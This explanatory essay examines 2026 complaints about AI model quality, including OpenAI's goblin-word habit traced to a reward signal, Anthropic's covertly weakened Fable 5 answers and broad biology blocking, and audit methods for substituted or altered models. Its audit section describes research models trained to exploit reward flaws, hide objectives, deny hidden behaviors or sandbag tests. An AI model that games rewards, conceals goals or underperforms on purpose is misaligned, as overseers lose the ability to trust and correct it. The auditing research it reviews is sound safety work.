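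Regular users already knew about the goblins. After the release of GPT-5.4, pants2 reported in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that ChatGPT used "goblin" or "gremlin" in more than half of their conversations, in phrases such as "legal goblins". Many more people learned of the habit when the instruction was discovered, and people began to guess at the reason.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* considered whether the creatures were canary words, which are planted in a prompt so that its owner can tell when someone has tampered with or extracted it. The reporter doubted this because canary words would be more random. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who worked on Codex, denied it. When a Google employee posted logs in which his GPT-5.5 agent kept calling things goblins, Pash replied that this was "one of the reasons" for the instruction.

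OpenAI had noticed the goblin habit in GPT-5.1 five months before Ars Technica wrongly inferred that it was new in GPT-5.5 (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026)). The inference was reasonable because the instructions for earlier models in the same file didn't ban talking about goblins, but that meant only that OpenAI had not tried to suppress the habit this way before.

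Wired's *OpenAI Really Wants Codex to Shut Up About Goblins* suggested that agent programs might bring out odd behavior because they add so many instructions and stored facts to the prompt. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected several guesses that blamed training instead. The blogger slatestarcodex thought that a couple of the people who rate answers for OpenAI "must have been really into it", and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their taste. Another person guessed that the model had picked up the language of engineers, who call mysterious faults in code "cursed".

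The LessWrong author also gave five GPT-5 models the same prompt ten times each. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. The author took this as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback was responsible, but ten replies per model are far too few to support that conclusion. A model that mentions goblins in one reply out of 50 has about an 82% chance of not mentioning them in ten replies. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes asking the models whether goblins are good or bad, but a model's opinion of goblins is little evidence of how often it mentions them.

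### Where OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, the day after Gizmodo's article. It had first investigated in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

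GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and a second analysis found that "goblin" appeared disproportionately in replies written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI used these figures to test a rival explanation, that the model had merely picked up an internet trend. If it had, goblin mentions should have been spread fairly evenly across replies, with about 2.5% of them in Nerdy replies. Instead, Nerdy replies averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other replies.

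That rules out a trend that affected everything equally, but not one among people who write in a nerdy style, which the Nerdy prompt might have brought out in the model. It also doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of training, so OpenAI had to look at the training itself to do that.

The researchers used Codex to compare training replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the replies with creatures higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the score, that should have happened in about half.

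This is more direct evidence than OpenAI published for its account of GPT-4o's flattery. Both replies answered the same task, so the result can't be due to some tasks suiting goblins better than others. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference in scores.

The reward explained why Nerdy replies had so many goblins, but OpenAI had applied it only in training with the Nerdy prompt, and users who hadn't chosen that personality saw goblins too. The researchers tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. A model uses the same weights for all its personalities, so training that changes its habits in one can change them in the others.

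OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. Developers often use a model's own replies as examples in later supervised fine-tuning. Suppose five in a thousand playful replies mention a goblin at first, and the reward raises this to 20 in a thousand. If OpenAI then uses such replies to fine-tune the next model, that model starts out more likely to mention goblins, and another round with the same reward raises the rate further, even if no engineer wants or notices the change.

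Two facts support this account. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, and the Nerdy prompt can't have caused those mentions because OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. However, OpenAI did not report training a model without the suspect examples to see whether the goblins disappeared, so the loop's contribution is less certain than the reward's.

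Slatestarcodex had come closest by guessing that training had exaggerated somebody's approval of goblins. OpenAI did not say whether people or another model had produced the Nerdy scores, so the approval may not have come from people. Wired's idea about long prompts fits only to the extent that a prompt could make the habit more visible. None of the guesses in these articles and posts involved the Nerdy personality. Outsiders could have found that connection by switching personalities and counting mentions of goblins, but OpenAI had retired Nerdy in mid-March, about six weeks before most people took an interest.

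The verbal tic was an unintended result of OpenAI's attempt to encourage a playful style. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the researchers found the cause, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex as a stopgap. Its postmortem includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can see how often GPT-5.5 then brings up goblins.

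## Complaints in mid-2026 that traced to deliberate changes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within hours AI researchers were accusing the company of sabotaging their work. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the dispute began with a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. There, Anthropic disclosed that it had made Fable give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user.

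In most earlier disputes, users noticed a change and then looked for a reason. The critics Goldman quoted were instead objecting to what they had read, and none of them described a bad answer they had received.

### What Anthropic built into Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small number of vetted partners, but Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers, automated systems that check for attempts to copy the model by distillation and for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development. At launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, and the user saw a notice.

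Anthropic's test results show that even a visible safeguard can lower a model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. About 21% of Fable's attempts set off a safeguard, and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on the whole test, finished those. If the interrupted tasks had been typical, the mixture of Fable and Opus should have scored about 86.9%, so either those tasks were unusually hard for Opus or changing models partway lowered the score. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable 80%. A customer who found Fable worse than Mythos at certain tasks could have been right, even though the two models had identical weights.

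Anthropic treated frontier AI development differently. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage, in which the company wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead limit Fable's effectiveness, and it gave three examples of how:

- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.
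- A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its output toward or away from some behavior.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often extra ones that a server can switch on for some requests and leave off for others.

A server using fine-tuning this way would in effect run a different model under the same name, as some customers had accused Anthropic of doing in 2025. Anthropic did not say which methods it had used. It later disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user could easily have taken for a bug. The company did not say in the original passage or in its apology how much weaker the answers became in the version it released.

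Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations used Claude about as much as other customers did, the safeguards would have affected roughly 30% of their traffic. They may well have used it more, which would make the share smaller.

### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic worried that Claude would speed up AI development in general and, in particular, help other companies build dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also work against people willing to break them.

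This is a reason to restrict the model but not to hide the restriction. Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reposted. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

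False positives do more harm when the safeguard is hidden. A researcher who sees a notice loses a few minutes and knows why. Without one, she might spend days debugging code that the model wrote badly because of Anthropic's software, or conclude that her idea doesn't work. Hidden safeguards also make ordinary mistakes harder to interpret, since anyone working on AI training now has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

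Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made much the same complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even frustrating ones. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and he asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly. He suspected the measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety.

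Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. He thought AI would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. A visible notice does not address that objection. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the episode helped people who argue that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

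The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* said Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, whether for safety, competition or a little of both. But it called the hidden version of the restriction "a serious mistake". This seems the most sensible position on the evidence. The restriction would serve both motives, so its existence doesn't show which mattered more to Anthropic, and the case against hiding it doesn't depend on the motive.

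### Anthropic makes the safeguard visible

Anthropic quickly backed down, telling Fortune on 10 June that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards for AI development visible. According to the revised system card of 11 June, Opus answers flagged requests in Claude's apps, and the user sees which model replied. Through the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

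This was close to what Lambert had asked for. He praised the speed of the change but thought it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had lost. Willison welcomed the visibility but wrote that dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better.

Anthropic also replaced the original description in the system card and noted this in a changelog, but the revised card no longer includes the sentence about safeguards that users would not see. Willison and Lambert had both copied that sentence.

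The hidden safeguard was deliberate degradation, since its purpose was to make some answers worse. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance in September 2025 that it never intentionally degraded quality because of "demand or other factors". It doesn't contradict the narrower denial in the postmortem later that month, which covered only demand, time of day and server load. The safeguard also doesn't support the theory that Anthropic weakens Claude to save money, because the company gave a different reason for it and estimated that almost all requests were unaffected.

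### Blocked biology questions

Biologists also had grounds for complaint, but Anthropic had not hidden the biology safeguard. Some criticism did not distinguish it from the hidden safeguard on frontier AI development. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude refusing to help with AI for cancer and then "becoming a bit dumb" about AI for Alzheimer's disease. Under the launch policy, a flagged biology question would have received a notice and an answer from Opus, and only requests flagged as frontier AI development would have received secretly weakened answers.

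Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) confirmed that the company had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Anthropic had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but argued that harmless and dangerous biology can look alike. For example, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that building a narrower classifier first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

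So the company released the broad version and then revised it. Staff rewrote the rules for which biology questions the classifier should catch, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could then answer many more everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had become the fallback model.

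A biologist who found Fable disappointing in June was therefore probably judging Opus, but could have discovered this from the notice.

Programmers later faced a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users who thought Fable had become worse at this work after the change may have been right, and Anthropic had knowingly accepted the extra false flags.

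### GPT-5.6 Sol and its "juice"

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, some users complained that its reasoning had become shallower. One widely reposted claim was that the model's responses gave its internal "juice" value as 128, where users had previously seen 960.

"Juice" is a nickname for reasoning effort, and eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* had used the phrase "reasoning juice" before the release. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI showed how test performance changed with effort. Users normally choose a named setting instead of a number. According to Every, Sol's new "max" setting gave one agent more time to work, while "ultra" coordinated several agents on the same task. The juice value is presumably a number that OpenAI's software uses behind such settings.

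A number that a model reports about itself is weak evidence, because the model has no direct way to measure it. If the harness writes the value into the hidden instructions, the model can copy it. Otherwise, the model may still produce a plausible number when asked, especially if the question mentions 960 or the model finds other people's posts through a web search.

A correctly copied number can still be misread. Two users may get different values because they chose different settings, use different products or belong to different groups in an A/B test. In a task with several agents, the main agent and its helpers may also have different values. The scale is unclear as well, so a fall from 960 to 128 doesn't necessarily mean the model reasons 7.5 times less. If the value works as an upper limit, a question that needs little reasoning might get the same answer at either value.

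This time the suspicion was partly right. Thibault Sottiaux, the "Tibo" of the Codex team's 2025 investigation, denied that OpenAI had nerfed the model, according to reposts of his reply. Android Authority reported on 13 July that he had also described experiments with different reasoning efforts, or "juice values", especially when several agents worked together. OpenAI had briefly reduced the reasoning effort in a test and then restored it.

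He confirmed that the values exist, that OpenAI can change them without releasing a new model, and that it had lowered at least one. In the coverage, he did not confirm the figures 960 and 128 or give the test's dates, the share of users in it, or its effect on their results. A user who had a bad session that week could not tell whether the test was responsible.

#### Other changes in the same week

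Android Authority reported that OpenAI had also cut the amount of text Codex could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 to reduce usage. Under the new limit, the harness would have to summarize a 300,000-token conversation that would previously have fit. The Codex team had found in 2025 that performance fell as summaries accumulated. Some users who thought Sol was reasoning less may therefore have been seeing it lose track of earlier work.

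Other customers complained of the opposite, that Sol used too much of their allowance. In the forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a subscriber reported that one fix of about 40 lines, at medium effort, had used around 15% of a five-hour limit. The subscriber had seen Sottiaux explain that the limits were unchanged but that Sol used more tools and had more "juice".

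That explanation fits the first fix but not everything in the post. When the subscriber went back to GPT-5.5, tasks that had used 4–5% of the limit now used 9–12%. Sol's settings can't explain higher usage by a different model, though harder tasks could.

As with Claude Code in March, lower effort would save both customers' allowances and the company's computing power, so OpenAI had an ordinary product reason to test it. There is also some evidence that OpenAI was not short of computing power. On 12 July, Willison (2026) quoted Sottiaux announcing that OpenAI was temporarily lifting a usage limit after an "intense" 48 hours. Willison thought OpenAI seemed confident that it would not have to ration GPT-5.6 the way Anthropic was rationing Fable 5. A company that badly needed to save computing power would be unlikely to let subscribers use more of it, although a lower effort value would reduce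 how much the extra usage required.

Whether the test was a "nerf" depends on the definition. It was temporary, and nothing Sottiaux disclosed suggests that OpenAI wanted worse answers. But the company knew from its own evaluations that performance depends on effort, so it had reason to expect that some people in the test would get worse results on hard tasks. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March, it displayed a message and let users switch back to the higher setting. Sottiaux explained OpenAI's reduction after the company had reversed it.

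OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not announcing such a test in advance, because people who know they have the weaker version may judge it more harshly. But it could have published the dates and results afterwards without biasing the test.

### Complaints without a published cause

Users complained about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause by early December. Without one, there is no good way to tell whether the complaints came from a fault, a deliberate change like July's, or users' own rising expectations.

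The next month OpenAI did acknowledge a possible problem with another model. In a status notice posted on 27 October, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), it wrote that it was investigating "a potential issue" and listed Chat Completions, Responses and Batch as the affected parts of the API. Other companies' software can use the first two to request answers, and Batch handles large groups of requests that can wait.

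The first notice included no symptoms or cause. Its title is also ambiguous, because companies use "degraded performance" on status pages for slow replies and errors as well as for bad answers. ChatGPT was not on the list, which might point to a fault in the servers or software behind the API rather than in the weights. This is weak evidence, because a company may not yet know how far a problem extends when it posts its first notice. OpenAI does not appear to have published a postmortem of this incident by early December either.

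The 2026 statements differ widely in how much they disclosed:

| Change or incident | Mechanism | Extent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, AI development | Hidden limits on effectiveness, with three example methods | About 0.03% of traffic | Avoid speeding up other developers |
| Fable 5, biology | Classifier that sends requests to Opus | Almost all biology queries at launch | Prevent misuse while refining the classifier |
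| GPT-5.6 Sol, effort | Lower effort value during a test | Not given in the coverage | Experimenting with effort, especially for several agents |
| 6.1 Sol, first notice | Not given | Three API services | Not given |

Anthropic's statements about Fable come closest to the detail of its September 2025 postmortem. The company explained what it did, why, and what it changed, but not how much the hidden safeguard reduced quality. Sottiaux's explanation of the Sol test is closer to OpenAI's April 2025 "short-term feedback" post about GPT-4o, which gave a general cause but left out most of what a user would need to check it.

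OpenAI could have published a postmortem of the Sol test that listed the effort values, the start and end times, the share of users who received the lower value, and how their results compared with everyone else's. With the times alone, a programmer could have checked whether her worst sessions fell within the test. Because the change was deliberate, the postmortem would not have needed to explain how a bug escaped testing.

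## What outside tests can and cannot settle

The dates in a postmortem are useful only to someone with a record of how the model behaved before, during and after them. The theories about Claude's decline in August 2025 predicted different patterns over time. A programmer could have told some of them apart if she had saved Claude's answers to a few hundred prompts in July and sent the same prompts through the API every day in August. If the answers had not changed, this would have pointed to Claude Code itself or to users' rising expectations.

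Researchers have developed several tests of this kind, mostly to catch companies that sell access to one model and serve another.

### Comparing samples of text

A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so a tester can't simply check whether two answers match. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared collections of answers, one from a genuine copy of a model and one from the service under test. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If the service runs the genuine model, its answers should match genuine answers at about as many positions as genuine answers match each other. To learn how large a gap chance can produce, they repeatedly compared the genuine model with itself.

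With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

The researchers then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a different model isn't necessarily worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in coding scores. The test also doesn't show what the company changed.

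The weights of Claude and GPT-4o are not public, so an outsider's only reference is answers that someone saved from the same service before the trouble started.

Serving the wrong model only some of the time makes detection harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a full-precision Llama model with answers from an 8-bit copy. When 20% came from the copy, the equality test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to recognize quantized models by their writing, but these did no better than chance. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Customers who suspected Anthropic of quantizing a fraction of requests would have had little chance of proving it with these methods, and a negative result would not have cleared the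 company.

A newer method detects partial substitution much better. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run the advertised model on their own computer and measure how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model. Honest companies use different temperatures and other settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less improbable. The method therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch and then counts the answers that still look unusually improbable, because another model's answers tend to stand out individually.

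With 200 requests, the researchers detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Their false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services they had classified as honest. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one version of the test, with long answers, it detected that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. A developer that quietly puts an older or newer version behind the same name may be making this kind of change. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or ChatGPT.

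### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These carry more information than the text, because a probability can move from 40% to 38% without changing which word appears. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. The numbers vary a little from request to request, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In controlled tests, they could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

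Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the text-comparison test. The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 services run by OpenAI. This supports but can't prove Ted Sanders's assurance that OpenAI doesn't change a model in its API without changing the name.

Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a site that connects customers to many AI companies, returned these probabilities. Anthropic's API did not return them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025, so nobody could have used this method on Claude that August.

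*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token. For a few, two tokens are so nearly tied that either may appear. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one appears. The researchers found these prompts by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer.

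They checked 53 services daily for 23 days, sending five of these prompts three times each to nearly all of them, and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

Sending a model 15 requests a day is a good way to discover that a company has replaced it for everyone. This test would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error in early August 2025. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, all 15 would have gone to the right servers on about 89% of days.

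### How many trials a benchmark needs

Customers mostly want to know whether the model still does the work, which a benchmark measures more directly. A public project called DailyBench ran standard tests on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Random variation would have been a problem even with more money. If a tracker runs 100 tasks a day on a model with a 70% success rate, daily scores can be expected to range from about 61% to 79% when nothing has changed.

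To compare two versions with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of trials needed for each is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For a fall from 70% to 67%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 trials per version. At 100 tasks a day, testing would take almost 38 days before the change and another 38 after it.

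A fault that affects only some requests can be much harder to find, even if it halves the success rate on those requests, say from 70% to 35%.

| Requests affected | Overall success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – |
| 0.8% | 69.72% | about 420,000 |
| 16% | 64.4% | about 1,100 |

The two percentages are the shares of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first and in the worst hour. Anthropic did not say how much worse the answers were, so the halving is an assumption. At ten cents a task, 420,000 trials would cost $42,000 for each version. The 1,100 trials would be affordable, but a tester would have had to run them all within the worst hour.

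Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers because differences in difficulty cancel out. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise about 18 false alarms a year if it is run every day.

Looking for a distinctive symptom can take far fewer trials than comparing success rates. If every answer from a wrong server carried an unmistakable mark, about 375 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing one, even if only 0.8% of requests went to a wrong server. The Hacker News reader who wanted Anthropic to label answers by hardware platform was proposing roughly this kind of mark.

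#### Why sticky routing breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that trials are independent, so where one request goes has no bearing on where the next one goes. Anthropic's sticky routing violated this assumption. In the extreme case, every request from an account goes to the same kind of server, and 16% of accounts get the wrong kind. A tester with one account then has an 84% chance of never seeing the fault, however many requests they send. In the other 16% of cases, success would fall to 35% and Claude's performance would seem to have collapsed.

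The tester needs more accounts as well as more requests. If each account sends 100 requests, the comparison takes roughly 52 accounts and 5,200 requests per version, instead of 1,100 requests. Real routing was less rigid than this calculation assumes, so the true number of requests would be between 1,100 and 5,200.

Mei and colleagues also assume that a company decides separately for each request whether to substitute a model, so their detection rates would not apply to a customer whose requests keep going to the same server.

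### Detecting a change and explaining it

Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about the changes the researchers had detected. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The researchers had good evidence that something had changed but could not tell whether the cause was a new model or new server software.

An audit designed to find substituted models has a similar weakness. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested how often such an audit raised an alarm after various changes:

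| What changed | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 8% |
| Temperature, by a lot | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 61% |
| The model itself | 78% |

The audit distinguishes a new model from a slightly different temperature fairly well, but not from a large change in reasoning effort. If a new model and a change in effort were equally likely beforehand, an alarm would raise the probability of a new model only to about 56%. The audit also estimates how much of the traffic has been replaced, and it gave 53% for a complete change of model and 14% for a change of effort. The estimate helps tell the two apart, but 14% could also mean that the company had replaced the model for some requests. In spring 2026, a Claude Code user with this tool might easily have mistaken Anthropic's lower effort setting for a cheaper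 model.

Testing the API separately from Claude Code can reveal more than a single alert that something has changed. If API tests had shown no change from February to April 2026, they would have supported Anthropic's account of that spring's complaints and counted against quantization as the cause, as long as API customers and Claude Code subscribers used the same servers. They would not have identified which part of Claude Code was at fault.

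#### The hidden-objectives audit

Causes in training are even harder to find from outside. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it did so. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

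The result suggests that people outside a company are at a serious disadvantage, but it is weak evidence by itself. Only one of the four teams had restricted access, and if one team had failed purely by chance, it would have been that team a quarter of the time. The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

Later work casts doubt on the value of weights alone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it would usually not admit to. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model, by using another AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that examined the model's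 internal calculations did worse, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone investigating a commercial model usually doesn't know how the developer trained it, so they can't know which tools to trust or how much weight to give a failed search.

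The agent never saw any training data, so *AuditBench* doesn't contradict the idea that data was what helped the three successful teams. Other studies also found mixed results for internal access. *Pando* (2026) found that when models explained their decisions honestly, asking them worked at least as well as every internal method. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three internal methods helped auditors find racial biases planted in medical models, but one of the three made them worse at finding an age bias. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) as a case where prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

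All these auditors were looking for an unknown behavior. In April 2025, everyone could already see that GPT-4o flattered people, and the dispute was about where the flattery came from. *AuditBench*'s agent also found flattery reliably just by chatting. But Sheshadri and colleagues produced the same 14 behaviors with two different kinds of training, so a behavior alone doesn't reveal its origin. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal by comparing training outputs with their scores, data that no outsider had.

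### Checking the developer's account

A company that has upset its customers has good reason to prefer an innocent explanation. A bug calls for a repair and an apology, while a secret decision to save money could lead to refunds, cancellations and lawsuits. The company holds nearly all the evidence and chooses which findings to publish. It can also be honestly mistaken, as the Codex team was when it missed the slowdown that Fitch later reported.

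Some claims in a postmortem are nevertheless much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What outsiders might check | What only the company's records show |
|---|---|---|
| The fault began and ended on certain dates | Answers saved before, during and after | Which change staff made on those dates |
| A line in the system prompt reduced quality | The model's results with and without the line | What tests showed before release |
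| A reward signal caused a habit | How often the habit appears in different versions or personalities | The scores and training outputs |
| A fault affected 16% of requests | Nothing, unless answers carry a server label | Routing logs |
| Nobody meant to reduce quality | Very little | Internal messages and records of decisions |

By comparing results at busy and quiet hours, outsiders can partly test Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of the time of day. If 3,750 trials at each time showed no difference, a drop of three points or more would be unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. A consistent difference would not prove that anyone intended it.

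Developers could make such checks easier. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and found that none let outsiders confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in its safety tests. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and its customers still had to trust that they were getting that version. None of the nine disclosed how it had routed a request. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so this kind of identification is practical.

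Six of the nine also had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competitors in ways that might cover it. An independent researcher who monitored Claude or ChatGPT every day could therefore risk losing access.

Cai and colleagues favored a hardware solution. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. In the researchers' test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced total output by less than 3%. Such records could settle an accusation of quantization, but they would not reveal a bug such as Anthropic's top-k fault, because faulty software would also receive a valid signature.

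#### Assessors inside the companies

People with access to internal records could check what outsiders can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done something similar for a developer's safety claims. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer of a postmortem could likewise compare the published share of misrouted requests with the routing logs, and read what engineers wrote on the day they made the change.

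Outside reviewers are not always free to publish what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

More recent agreements give assessors greater freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

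Complaints about quality probably fall outside this work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a check on "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Flattery that encourages someone to stop taking medication might count as a safety problem, but a coding assistant that forgets its plan probably would not. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have asked an embedded assessor to verify a postmortem about the quality of its products.
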